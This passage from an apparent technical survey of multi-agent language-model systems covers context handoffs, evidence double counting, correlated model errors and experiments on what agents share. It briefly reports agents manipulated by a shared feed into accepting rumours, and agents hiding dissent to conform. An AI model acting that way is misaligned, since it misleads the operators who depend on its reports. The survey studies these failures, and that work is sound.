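However, a handoff after every transaction is wasteful. For long ledgers, the best number of steps per agent is about √(2*h*/(*λk*)), which is 4.5 here. The table shows the chance of getting the whole ledger right under the same assumptions.

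| Transactions in the ledger | One agent throughout | Fresh agent for every transaction | Fresh agent for every five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 56% | 71% |
| 50 | 6% | 22% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 5% | 16% |

If a crowded context did no harm, the handoffs would have no benefit and one agent would always do at least as well. Anchan and Sen use this point to reconcile their result with the theorem of Ao and colleagues, which assumes an ideal decision-maker that reads a long record just as well as a short one.

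The benefit comes from clearing the context, which does not require a second agent. A single agent that stops every five transactions, writes itself a note and restarts from it would gain and lose the same amounts in this model. A fusion centre could likewise read the guards' transcripts one at a time and keep notes, but it might leave out a detail, such as the accountant's hotel booking, that becomes important only in light of a later transcript.

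For a task with a million handoffs to keep a reasonable chance of success, each handoff must lower that chance by no more than about a millionth. Anchan and Sen point to a system that solved a million-step Towers of Hanoi puzzle with a fresh context for every step. Each step passed on the exact position of every disk, so the message left out nothing the next step needed. The state of a security investigation has no description that is both this compact and complete.

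### Testing the ledger model

The effect of a long context depends on what counts as a failure. In a pilot, Anchan and Sen gave gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, arithmetic problems preceded by up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. The share of wrong answers rose only from 5.5% with the shortest context to 6% with the longest. But with longer contexts, the model more often failed to follow an instruction to put its answer on a line in a set format. It left the line out in none of the 200 runs with the shortest context and in 51 of the 200 with the longest. A program that looked for the line would have counted all 51 as failures, although the number was right in 47 of them.

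Their main test used the same model on ledgers whose steps depended on one another. Some transactions released an earlier hold or reversed an earlier payment but gave only its reference number, so the agent had to find the amount in its context or in a handoff note. One system was a single agent in one long conversation. The other started a new agent every five transactions and gave it a note of up to about 300 tokens with the balance, the open holds and the last twelve transactions. Both systems worked through the same 100 ledgers at each length.

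The single agent's failure rate per step rose from 2.7% when its context was below 2,000 tokens to 71% when it was above 36,000. To measure the handoff loss, Anchan and Sen ran twelve transactions on each of 100 separate ledgers, then ran the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once from a note. The agents with notes made fewer mistakes (2.0% of steps against 5.2%) because their contexts were much shorter. After correcting for context length, Anchan and Sen found a loss of 0.036 per handoff, which lowers the chance of success by about 3.5%.

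With these measurements, the model put the crossover at ten transactions and predicted how often each system would succeed on longer ledgers.

| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Fresh agents, predicted | Fresh agents, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

All the predictions were within 9 percentage points of the results, and the fresh agents scored higher than the single agent at every length. The scores leave out fees, which are a percentage of the running balance, because one early mistake would make every later fee wrong. The fresh agents also scored higher on the final balance alone, by 64% to 49%, 18% to 4% and 10% to 0%. With 100 transactions, the single agent processed about 2 million input tokens per ledger because it reread its growing history at every step, while the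 fresh agents together processed 0.2 million.

This is good evidence that a crowded context can do more harm than handoffs, but weaker evidence for the ledger length at which it starts to. Anchan and Sen ran no ledgers shorter than 20 transactions, so they never saw the single agent win, and their measurements are consistent with a crossover anywhere from 6 to 27 transactions. Their estimate of the handoff loss is also too imprecise to rule out zero. They derived the single agent's failure curve from the same runs as its success rates, so only the figures for the fresh agents are predictions. They also settled the details of the analysis after all the runs were complete.

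The test also covered only one task and one small model, set to low reasoning effort. A model that handles long contexts better would have a later crossover. The agents worked one after another on a single record, so the experiment did not test whether a centre combines several agents' evidence better from transcripts or from reports.

### Many rough sensors or a few precise ones

Bandwidth limits how much the links can carry, even if the centre could read more. If the sensors can send *R* bits in total, the designer can use *R* sensors that send one bit each or fewer sensors that send more bits each. Chamberland and Veeravalli (2003), in *Decentralized detection in sensor networks*, analysed this choice for sensors that share a wireless channel. They used Chernoff information, which is how much an observation adds to the error exponent. They found that *R* one-bit sensors are best if one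 bit can preserve at least half of the Chernoff information in a raw observation.

A sensor that sends two or more bits uses at least twice as much of the budget as a one-bit sensor. It conveys at most as much information as the raw observation, which is assumed to be at most twice what one bit conveys. Replacing it with two one-bit sensors therefore loses no information.

The nine agents with noisy readings in the earlier voting example meet this condition, because a vote keeps 63% of a raw reading's error exponent. With a budget of 18 bits, nine agents that send two bits each can be right at most about 94% of the time, which is the accuracy of a centre that sees their raw readings. Eighteen agents that each send a one-bit vote are right 96% of the time. In *Wireless Sensors in Distributed Detection Applications* (2007), Chamberland and Veeravalli note that the condition holds for several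 important cases, including detecting a known signal in Gaussian noise, and that the first few bits usually capture most of what an observation can contribute to detection.

The theorem assumes that the observations are independent and identically distributed given the truth, that the budget is large, and that extra sensors are available. *Optimality of Rate Balancing in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2015) argues that the last assumption is often unrealistic, because hardware and space limit the number of sensors. For a fixed number of sensors, *Rate Allocation for Decentralized Detection in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2015) shows that dividing the bits equally among them is best if each additional bit from a sensor adds no more Chernoff information than the one before.

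Fleets of AI agents usually fit these assumptions poorly. A second agent reading the same mail log adds no new observation of the mail server, so the company cannot replace one detailed report with two rough, independent ones. The guards also hold different kinds of evidence, and one may have a fact that takes a whole sentence to report. The result is more relevant to a fleet of many similar agents that watch different laptops for signs of the same attack.

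A limited link also makes it valuable to combine evidence before sending it. *The CEO problem* (Berger, Zhang and Viswanathan, 1996) describes a chief executive who wants to follow a stream of data that agents can observe only with noise. Together, the agents can send the executive a fixed number of bits per second. If they can pool their observations first, a large enough group can remove nearly all the noise and use its bits to describe the stream itself. The executive's error can then be made as small as desired, provided the link can carry the stream. If each agent must report separately, no finite number of bits per second achieves this, however many agents there are. A fleet with ample bandwidth between agents but little to headquarters therefore has a reason to put a fusion centre on the agents' side of the limited link.

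### What late news costs

During a live attack, evidence keeps arriving, and agents several links away receive it late. In *A Fundamental Limit in Decentralized Decision-Making*, Carpentiero, Scala and colleagues (2026) worked out the smallest loss that any decentralised method can have in this situation, compared with a centre that receives everyone's data at once. In their model, every agent makes a new observation in each round and exchanges messages only with its neighbours. A neighbour's data arrive in the same round, and each further link adds a round of delay.

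Under the best decentralised method, an agent's chance of error eventually falls at the same exponential rate as the centre's, which agrees with the result of Bajović and colleagues for well-connected networks. But the agent's chance of error stays higher than the centre's by a constant factor unless the agent receives all the useful evidence without delay. In effect, the agent stays a fixed number of rounds behind the centre, however long it waits. When all agents have equally good evidence, this lag is the average delay with which their data arrive. When some agents have better evidence, the delays in their data usually count for more.

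The lag depends heavily on the network's shape. In a ring of 25 agents where messages travel in one direction, the lag is 11 rounds. In the researchers' example, where each observation is only weak evidence, this makes an error about 30 times as likely as with a centre. The lag in a ring grows in proportion to the number of agents, reaching 23.5 rounds with 50. In a random network of 50 agents with about four links each, it is only about 1.8 rounds. It is zero in a full mesh, so four guards who can all message one another directly would lose nothing by doing without a centre.

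Carpentiero and colleagues assume that observations are independent across agents and rounds, and that each agent knows exactly how probable its observations are under each hypothesis. They also assume that messages can travel from any agent to any other. Language models that read logs are unlikely to meet the first two conditions. The permanent lag also depends on a steady supply of new evidence. If the guards are using a fixed set of logs to investigate last week's theft, they can catch up with the centre by passing everything on until it has reached everyone.

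The centre also has to wait for data. In *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that a remote cloud server can run larger models with longer contexts, but is less suitable for urgent decisions because data takes longer to reach it. An update can also arrive intact after the receiving agent has reasoned from old information, and redundant messages can delay useful ones.

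Agents can reach the best decentralised performance without sending raw data. For each observation it makes, an agent sends the probability of that observation under each hypothesis, labelled with its own name. It also forwards the labelled probabilities it receives from others. This requires the agents to store and send a lot of data. In a more common method that requires less, each agent keeps only a running average with its neighbours, much as in the network of Bajović and colleagues. In the researchers' example with Gaussian noise, this method always falls short of the best decentralised performance, because an agent cannot tell which evidence in an averaged belief it has already counted.

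## Evidence counted twice and errors that agents share

An agent that receives a belief without the evidence behind it may count the same evidence twice. Suppose an agent starts from a 50% chance of an attack, checks its records and arrives at 70%. It tells five others that have no evidence of their own, and each passes the figure on to the orchestrator. The orchestrator should still conclude 70%. If it treats the five messages as independent findings, it multiplies their odds of 7 to 3 and gets (7/3)<sup>5</sup>, or about 69 to 1, which is a probability of 98.6%.

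Engineers call counting the same evidence twice double counting, rumour propagation or data incest. An agent can also count its own opinion twice. *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (2013) gives the example of a diner who posts a poor rating of a restaurant. A second diner, influenced by it, posts another. The first diner reads the second rating, takes it as confirmation and posts a third.

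### How loops multiply evidence

A mesh has many routes between any two agents, whereas a chain or a tree has only one, so in a mesh evidence can reach an agent several times and return to the agent that sent it. Suppose the four guards are all connected, and in every round each adds the log-odds it receives from the others to its own. The login agent starts at 70% and the rest at 50%. After one round all four are at 70%, which is correct. In the second round each guard adds up four copies of the same evidence and reaches 96.7%. In the third it adds up sixteen copies and puts the chance that there is no attack at less than one in 700,000, although no guard has observed anything new since the start. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents* (2024) shows how the same repeated counting can arise when language-model agents update their beliefs at different times.

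A centre that receives labelled raw observations avoids counting the same evidence twice. If the same login record arrives by three routes, the centre can recognise it by its label and keep one copy. This protection comes from the labels rather than the centre's position, so guards in a mesh can discard duplicates just as well if they forward labelled records. The orchestrator in the opening example sat at the hub of a star but was still misled because its messages had no labels.

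### Tracking, subtracting and hedging

Fleets that cannot send everything to everyone can attach provenance to each summary, which is a record of the observations behind it. This record grows with every exchange, and Forsling, Sjanic and colleagues call keeping track of common information cumbersome or even impossible in general in *Decentralized Data Fusion*. Language models make this harder because, as Hu and colleagues point out, a message's origin may no longer be explicit once an agent has absorbed the message into its context or memory, even though a network can verify where the message came from.

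Another remedy is to remove the evidence that two agents already share before combining their estimates. Suppose the login agent sends its 70% to the traffic agent, whose own evidence doubles the odds from 7:3 to 14:3, or 82%. The traffic agent sends that figure back. If the login agent multiplies those odds by its own, it counts its evidence twice and gets 92%. If it first divides out the 7:3 it sent, it gets the correct 82%.

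A channel filter does this bookkeeping separately on each link. *Exact and Approximate Heterogeneous Bayesian Decentralized Data Fusion* (2021) gives the conditions under which every agent then recovers the estimate a centre would have made: the network has no loops, agents send at every step without delay, and the system is linear with Gaussian noise. The filter fails in networks with loops because it records only what passes over its own link. If the login agent's evidence reaches the mail agent both directly and through the traffic agent, neither link's filter records the overlap.

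Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann introduced a method in 1997, covariance intersection, that needs no record at all. It combines two estimates, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, whose covariance matrices *P*<sub>1</sub> and *P*<sub>2</sub> describe how uncertain each is in every direction. The fused estimate *x* and its covariance *P* are

*P*<sup>−1</sup> = *ωP*<sub>1</sub><sup>−1</sup> + (1 − *ω*)*P*<sub>2</sub><sup>−1</sup>

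*x* = *P*(*ωP*<sub>1</sub><sup>−1</sup>*x*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *ω*)*P*<sub>2</sub><sup>−1</sup>*x*<sub>2</sub>),

where the user picks the weight *ω*, between 0 and 1, that makes *P* smallest. The inverse of a covariance matrix measures information. The usual formula for independent estimates adds both amounts in full, whereas here the two weights sum to one, so fusing an estimate with a copy of itself changes nothing.

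Suppose two drones locate the same vehicle. The first has an error variance of 1 from east to west and 4 from north to south, and the second has the reverse. If their errors are independent, the fused variance on each axis is 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8. Covariance intersection, with *ω* = 1/2, gives 1/(1/2 + 1/8) = 1.6. Both methods give the same position here and differ only in the uncertainty they assign to it. With the worst possible correlation between the drones' errors, the true variance can reach 1.44 along either axis and at most 1.6, along a diagonal. This limit holds for any correlation, provided that neither drone understates its own uncertainty, as *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) notes.

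The method loses precision if the drones' errors really are independent, because it then reports twice the true variance. For a single quantity, a second estimate of equal quality brings no gain, because it might be a copy of the first. Two estimates with a variance of 1 fuse to 1 instead of 0.5. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues proved in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that no better bound exists for two estimates when their correlation is completely unknown. In *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation*, Funk, Dagan and colleagues (2023) obtained tighter bounds by using the designer's partial knowledge of which errors are independent.

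The counterpart for probabilities is to average the log-odds instead of adding them. This gives 70% for the five relayed reports of 70%, which is correct, but it also gives 70% for five independent reports of 70%, when the right answer is 98.6%.

### Language models and copied reports

Agreeing reports alone are not enough to determine how likely they are to be right. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves this with two such reports, each 70% reliable. The probability that they are right is 70% if the second is a copy of the first and 84.5% if it is independent. The reports look identical in both cases, so any estimate based on them alone must be off by at least 7 percentage points in one case.

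Bara also measured the effect of counting evidence twice, using a small language model. The model read short memos about invented companies and worked out each company's revenue from three figures. A program then combined several readings into an estimate with a 95% interval. When the program treated readings of the same memo as independent, its intervals contained the true revenue 94% of the time with one reading but only 26% of the time with 32. With sixteen readings of sixteen different memos, the intervals contained the true revenue 93% of the time, so combining many readings did no harm when each had its own source.

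A fleet without provenance records might try to spot copies by their similarity. Bara tested this by grouping reports by the similarity of their explanations. Changing the style of the explanations shifted the average number of groups by 1.4, while going from one real source to four shifted it by 0.04. Bara imposed the styles artificially as a stress test, but rewording also hides copies in more natural text. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, ran a standard duplicate detector on news articles. It linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the 600 rewrites by three language models. Agents reword most of what they pass on, so a fleet should record sources when agents first read them rather than try to reconstruct them later.

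Telling models that several reports are copies of one source has uneven effects. Metales and colleagues showed four models 80 false claims about invented people, which the models had no other way to check. Llama 3.2, a small open model, accepted 6% of the claims when it saw one news report and 71% when it saw three identical reports from different outlets. A note that all three were reprints of one wire story made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, accepted 64% with one report, 76% with three, and none with three and the note. That is an overreaction, since three reprints should count as much as one report. All the models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so the note led Gemini to reject true claims as well. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that language models checking medical claims gave too much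 credit to several papers from one clinical trial, even though they could tell that the papers came from the same trial.

A second report from the same source may contain something new, so counting every source exactly once is also the wrong rule. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) describes a test in which the correct answer is known exactly. Two sources each issue three yes-or-no reports, each report is right 65% of the time, and the prompt gives the correlation between errors within a source. If those errors are independent, three agreeing reports from one source are worth three independent reports. They are worth 1.7 at a correlation of 0.3 and 1.3 at a correlation of 0.6. They are worth one only if they are exact copies.

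Shao and colleagues then told four models to count only the first report from each source. When the reports erred independently, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, which raised their root-mean-square error from almost zero to about 21 percentage points. The instruction also made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate in that condition, but more accurate when the reports were copies. A blanket instruction can therefore make the most capable models less accurate, since they may already weigh dependent reports correctly when they know the degree of dependence. Most fleets do not know the degree of dependence and would have to estimate it from past cases.

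### Why adding agents stops helping

Agents can also agree on a wrong answer when every one of them has its own evidence, because they make the same mistakes. Suppose *n* agents estimate the same quantity, each with an error variance of *v*, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*. The variance of the sum of their errors has *n* terms of size *v*, one for each agent, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of size *ρv*, two for each pair. Dividing by *n*<sup>2</sup> gives the variance of the average:

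*v*(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*).

Adding agents shrinks only the second term. If *ρ* = 0.5, the variance can never fall below *v*/2, the variance that two independent agents achieve. In general, *n* agents reduce the variance as much as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones would, and that number can never exceed 1/*ρ*.

| Correlation between errors | Worth of 4 agents | Worth of 16 agents | Limit for any number |
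|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 6.4 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The table applies to agents that are all equally accurate and equally correlated with one another. If some are more accurate than others, or less correlated with the rest, a weighted average can do better than the table shows.

Bara's memo readers show the floor in practice. A program that accounted for all the readings coming from one memo, but treated the readers' errors as independent, was still overconfident. Its 95% intervals contained the truth as little as 85% of the time. The errors had a correlation of about 0.72. When Bara corrected for this, using an estimate from separate memos, the intervals contained the truth 94% to 95% of the time. Bara chose this correction only after seeing the simpler method fail, so this result is less secure than the main one.

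### How often models err together

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines rough numerical estimates made by fifteen small models. For a given question and run, two agents running the same model deviated from its typical answer with almost no correlation. Averaging repeated answers therefore removes that scatter, but it leaves the model's typical error on the question, which different models tended to share. Across 105 pairs of models, the correlation in this typical error averaged 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to a few extreme questions.

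Larger models show the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another 14,042. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second. If models picked wrong answers at random, the rates would be 13% and 33%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, but so did pairs of accurate models that had neither in common. Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed, since some wrong options would tempt any test-taker and faulty answer keys would add to the agreement. But agents in a fleet that all choose the same tempting wrong option still share an error, even if other test-takers would choose it too.

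In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, the three models together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those figures come from earlier research on other questions. Surprising events make every forecaster wrong in the same direction, so part of the 0.77 may be due to the questions rather than the models.

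Pairwise correlation can also understate how often all the agents in a fleet fail together. Suppose three agents are each wrong half the time, and the errors of any two are independent. All three could be wrong together in a quarter of cases or in none, and the pairwise correlations would be zero either way. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured the joint failure rate for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. No vote among these models can score above 94.8% on the 330 problems, because a vote can only pick an answer that some member gave. A fleet that pools partial evidence and works out a new answer does not have this limit.

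### Whether mixing models helps

Mixing models helps when their mistakes differ, but models of different brands can still make the same mistakes. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that two diverse agents could match or beat sixteen identical ones. They used three models of seven to eight billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and compared the mixture with the average of the three models used alone. That comparison does not show whether the mixture beats the best of the three, which a designer would want to know.

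Chen made that comparison with stronger models, with less encouraging results. The best of 15 models scored 92.3% on a mix of standard tests, while always choosing the best model for each question would have scored 96.7%. Chen tried four automatic ways of making that choice, and none reliably closed any of the gap. A mixed group did beat repeated samples from a single model when the models were of similar quality. This fits the earlier example, in which adding two weak voters to a strong one lowered accuracy from 90% to 79%.

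Using models from different developers made their errors only slightly more independent. In Chen's data, errors had an average correlation of 0.53 between models from the same developer and 0.46 between models from different ones. On harder questions, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested a checker from Google's Gemma family on the work of Alibaba's Qwen models, on the expectation that it would share fewer errors with them than another Qwen would. But the Gemma judge and the larger Qwen judge made more similar errors than any other two different models, including the two sizes of Qwen. The checker that improved accuracy most, by 10 points, belonged to the set-up whose errors were least like those of the judge it replaced, but with only six set-ups this result is suggestive at best.

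A designer should therefore measure overlap instead of inferring it from labels. Tieman (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offers a first screen that takes little compute and is based on how much one model's raw outputs help compress another's. Across 38 models, it was better than similarity of meaning and capability alone at predicting which pairs would fail together.

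### One model in every seat

If all four guards run the same model, the decentralised fleet can still carry on after losing any one machine, but it has no protection against a misreading that all four copies share.

A central reader does not fix shared errors if it is another copy of the same model. It can correct mistakes that come from missing evidence, since it sees the foreign login beside the upload, but it cannot be relied on to correct a misreading it would have made itself. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models adopt another source's error more often when it matches an answer they already find plausible. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader overrated models weaker than itself because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Access to the original material does not guarantee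 a correction either. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that read one shared feed accepted more than half of the rumours it suggested, both by majority vote and when a judge with the original material reviewed their conclusions.

A central reader is at a small disadvantage if it reads the logs only once, because it keeps all of its random error, whereas several copies average some of theirs away. It can gain the same benefit by reading the logs several times.

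Operators cannot discover shared errors by watching for disagreement, because language models agree readily. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compared 45 human groups with groups of agents on the same task, and found that 51% of the human groups ended unanimous, against 85% of the agent groups. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) proves that when all the agents work from the same fixed representation of a case, no statistic of their outputs can distinguish a correct consensus from a mistaken one. To detect shared errors, operators need many cases whose answers they know from another source, such as past break-ins that investigators have confirmed. Even with 330 problems, Chen's 17 joint failures are consistent with a true joint failure rate anywhere between 3% and 8%.

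## Experiments on what agents should tell each other

The theorems on summaries and votes concern ideal readers. In 2026 several groups tested language models on tasks with known answers, fixing which agent knew what and varying what the agents could tell one another. The results suggest that agents exchanging only votes or probabilities fail when the answer depends on combining their evidence, while agents that pass on everything fail when the reader cannot find or work through the part that matters.

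### Sufficiency, selection and utilisation

Chu and Shen list three requirements for a successful exchange. Sufficiency means the message format can carry the information needed for the decision. Selection means the sender picks out the relevant facts and sends them. Utilisation means the reader draws the right conclusion from what arrives. A final score does not show which requirement was not met, so Chu and Shen used artificial tasks whose probabilities can be calculated exactly and checked which facts reached the final reader. They mainly tested two open-weight models from Alibaba, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, and used a small Google model, Gemma-4-E4B, as a check.

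Their test of sufficiency extended the connector example. One agent knew the connector type, capacity and temperature rating that a customer needed, and another knew those of the delivered product. When the agents reported only their probabilities of a match, combining them by Bayes' rule gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases with each of the three models. A reader that received the facts themselves was right in all 60. Both Qwen models had reported exactly the right probabilities, so better calibration could not have improved their results.

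The formula for reporting loss also predicted the size of the penalty. Chu and Shen built nine versions of another task that differed in how much the answer depended on joining two agents' facts. The predicted loss ranged from zero to 0.693 nats (one bit). For the 27B model, the measured penalty was within 0.020 nats of the prediction in all nine versions. The 9B model's results were much further from the predictions because it miscalculated some probabilities and misread some of the full evidence. The formula therefore predicts actual performance well only for models that make few mistakes of their own.

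### When it helps to ask first

Chu and Shen tested selection with their example of a table of 16 or 64 yes-or-no entries that one agent holds and another needs to consult. Messages could contain 64 tokens in total. When the agent holding the table did not know the question, a fixed rule sent as many entries as would fit. The reader answered 74 of 100 cases correctly, but many of those answers were lucky guesses, since the right entry had arrived in only 29 cases. When the reader first named the entry it needed, both Qwen models answered all 100 correctly.

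This advantage depended on a wasteful format that labelled every entry separately. When a program packed the table into a compact code, tables of up to 64 entries fitted within the limit, and the 27B model answered all 50 sampled cases correctly without anyone asking first. A packed table of 1,024 entries fitted within 256 tokens, but the model still got 3 of 25 cases wrong. The message contained the whole table, so this was a failure of utilisation. The model answered all 25 correctly after Chu and Shen raised its reasoning limit from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens.

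Asking first also solved all 25 cases and delivered only 28 tokens per case. But it took three model calls instead of one and used about eight times as many tokens of computation as reading the packed table with the lower reasoning limit.

Some models also fail to send their questions. In 32 of 50 exchanges, Gemma's question never reached the agent with the table, usually because Gemma had sent an empty message. Gemma answered 35 cases correctly when it was supposed to ask first, against 37 when the agent with the table simply sent what fitted. In the 16 cases where both the question and the right entry got through, Gemma was always correct.

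A coordinator's question can also be too narrow. *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models on 59 problems built from company filings. A coordinator that questioned agents one at a time did worse than a fixed rota in which each agent commented on the whole problem. The gap was 18 percentage points when each agent held one key fact, and 31 points when a single agent held all but one of the key facts. That agent nearly always got a turn, but the coordinator's question often covered only part of what it knew. The extra loss disappeared when the researchers replaced the question with "It is your turn to contribute".

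In the table task, the agent that asks knows exactly which entry it needs, but an orchestrator investigating a possible theft usually has to ask without knowing which details matter. If it asks the mail agent only about suspicious links, it may never learn about the accountant's hotel booking.

### Actions, probabilities and full responses

Agents that talk for several rounds might make up for short messages by refining them. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* compares agents that name only their preferred action with agents that exchange probabilities, beginning with a theoretical task called chained parity. In a version with three clues, the first agent knows *b*<sub>1</sub> and *b*<sub>3</sub>, and the second knows *b*<sub>2</sub>. Each clue is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The probability that "yes" is the right action is

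0.5 + 0.20*b*<sub>1</sub> + 0.15*b*<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>2</sub> + 0.10*b*<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>2</sub>*b*<sub>3</sub>.

Suppose the clues are +1, −1 and +1. The first agent cannot evaluate the last two terms without *b*<sub>2</sub>, so it puts the probability at 70% and says "yes". The second agent infers that *b*<sub>1</sub> is +1, adds its own clue and puts the probability at 55%, so it also says "yes". It would have said "yes" even if *b*<sub>2</sub> had been +1, because the probability would then have been 85%. The first agent therefore learns nothing about *b*<sub>2</sub>, and both agents keep saying "yes" however long they talk. With all three clues the probability is 45%, so "no" is the better action.

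If the agents exchange exact probabilities, the first agent can infer from the second's 55% that *b*<sub>2</sub> is −1, and can then work out the 45%. Every combination of the clues used so far gives a different number, so the number identifies the combination. Each round adds one clue until the agents have pooled them all.

Agents that exchange actions pick the worse option in a quarter of cases here. Because the evidence in those cases is nearly balanced, they are still right 70% of the time overall, compared with 72.5% for agents that exchange probabilities. The code also needs exact numbers and a first clue that is informative by itself. Without the 0.20 term, both agents would report 50% forever, as in the connector example.

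The researchers then tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini on mazes of six by six cells. Two agents each saw a different half of the maze and took turns for four rounds to work out the next move. Asking them to state probabilities instead of actions slightly improved success for GPT-4.1-mini, but for the other three models success was about the same or worse.

One explanation is that the stated probabilities were poorly calibrated. In a conversation, calibration has to hold for each combination of an agent's report and the message before it. For example, when an agent says 70% after hearing 90%, the move should be right 70% of the time. An agent that drifts towards whatever it has just heard will not be calibrated in this sense. The researchers trained a small neural network on 100 mazes to correct each report using the previous one, and passed the corrected figures to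 the next agent. After four rounds, this at least doubled every model's success rate compared with uncorrected probabilities.

However, a far simpler rule achieved much of the same gain. The mazes run from the top left corner to the bottom right, so the correct move is down or right 97% of the time. The rule replaced any report that favoured up or left with an even split between down and right. For GPT-5.4-nano, this did about as well as the trained correction. For GPT-5, the trained correction did slightly better after several rounds. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from adding knowledge about the mazes, and less from making the agents' uncertainty easier to use.

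Agents did worst when each received the other's full response, including its reasoning. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano solved almost no mazes this way, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of them when it had the whole map. This is evidence against forwarding long, noisy reasoning, but not against forwarding raw observations, because each agent sent a response about its half of the map rather than the half itself. The corrected probabilities also benefited from the 100 training mazes, while the full responses did not.

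### Facts that nobody mentions

Agents that can say anything may still leave out the facts that matter. Psychologists study this problem in human groups with the hidden-profile task, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. Each member receives some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has, without knowing which are which. The shared facts favour a wrong choice, but combining the private facts reveals the right one. Human groups tend to discuss mainly what everyone already knows, so they often choose wrongly.

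*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) turns this task into HiddenBench, a set of 65 problems for language models. In one problem, four agents choose between three places of refuge. They all know that West City, across a bridge, has well-supplied hotels, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. These two facts rule out the bridge only when combined. The other two agents hold facts that together rule out the tunnel to East Town. That leaves North Hill, which has a driveway as well as the trails.

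On three such problems, 12.5% of people chose correctly before discussion and 38.5% afterwards, compared with 60.4% of people who had all the facts from the start. The figures for GPT-4.1 were 0.8%, 23.3% and 73.3%. A vote before discussion is likely to pick a wrong answer, because the shared facts mislead everyone in the same direction.

Across all 65 problems and fifteen models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, agents with divided information averaged 30.1% after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with divided information, at 67.1%, while the GPT-5 models did either worse than the smaller GPT-4.1-mini or only slightly better. GPT-4.1 generated most of the problems, and the researchers kept only those that it usually solved with all the facts and rarely solved without them. This selection guaranteed a large gap before discussion,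 but discussion could still have closed more of it.

To locate the failure, Li and colleagues changed how the agents communicated on 18 of the problems:

| Form of communication | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Open discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Open discussion, with an extra agent that sums up each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Two rounds of facts and objections, then a vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
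| Every agent discloses everything it knows in the first round | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents could use the facts once they had them, so the main failure was in choosing which facts to share. Full disclosure worked well because there was little to disclose. The refuge problem has eleven facts, each about a sentence long, whereas the four guards' logs would not fit in the reader's context window. Asking agents to share everything was much less effective than making them do it. With that instruction, GPT-4.1 reached only 47% on three problems. Larger groups also gained less from discussion, which raised accuracy by 35 points with three agents and by less than one point with seven. However, the researchers had only five to seven problems for most group sizes.

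### Why agents keep quiet

An agent may hold back its facts because it goes along with the majority. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, modelled this with three rates. An agent that disagrees with the majority hides its view with probability *c*. An agent that hides its view then adopts the majority's answer with probability *a*. Visible dissent makes other agents reconsider and, on balance, corrects them at a rate *γ*. A small correct minority grows if open dissent wins over more agents than conformity loses, which means (1 − *c*)*γ* > *ca*, or

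*c* < *γ*/(*γ* + *a*).

With *a* = 0.5 and *γ* = 0.6, for example, the minority can win only if agents hide their disagreement less than about 55% of the time.

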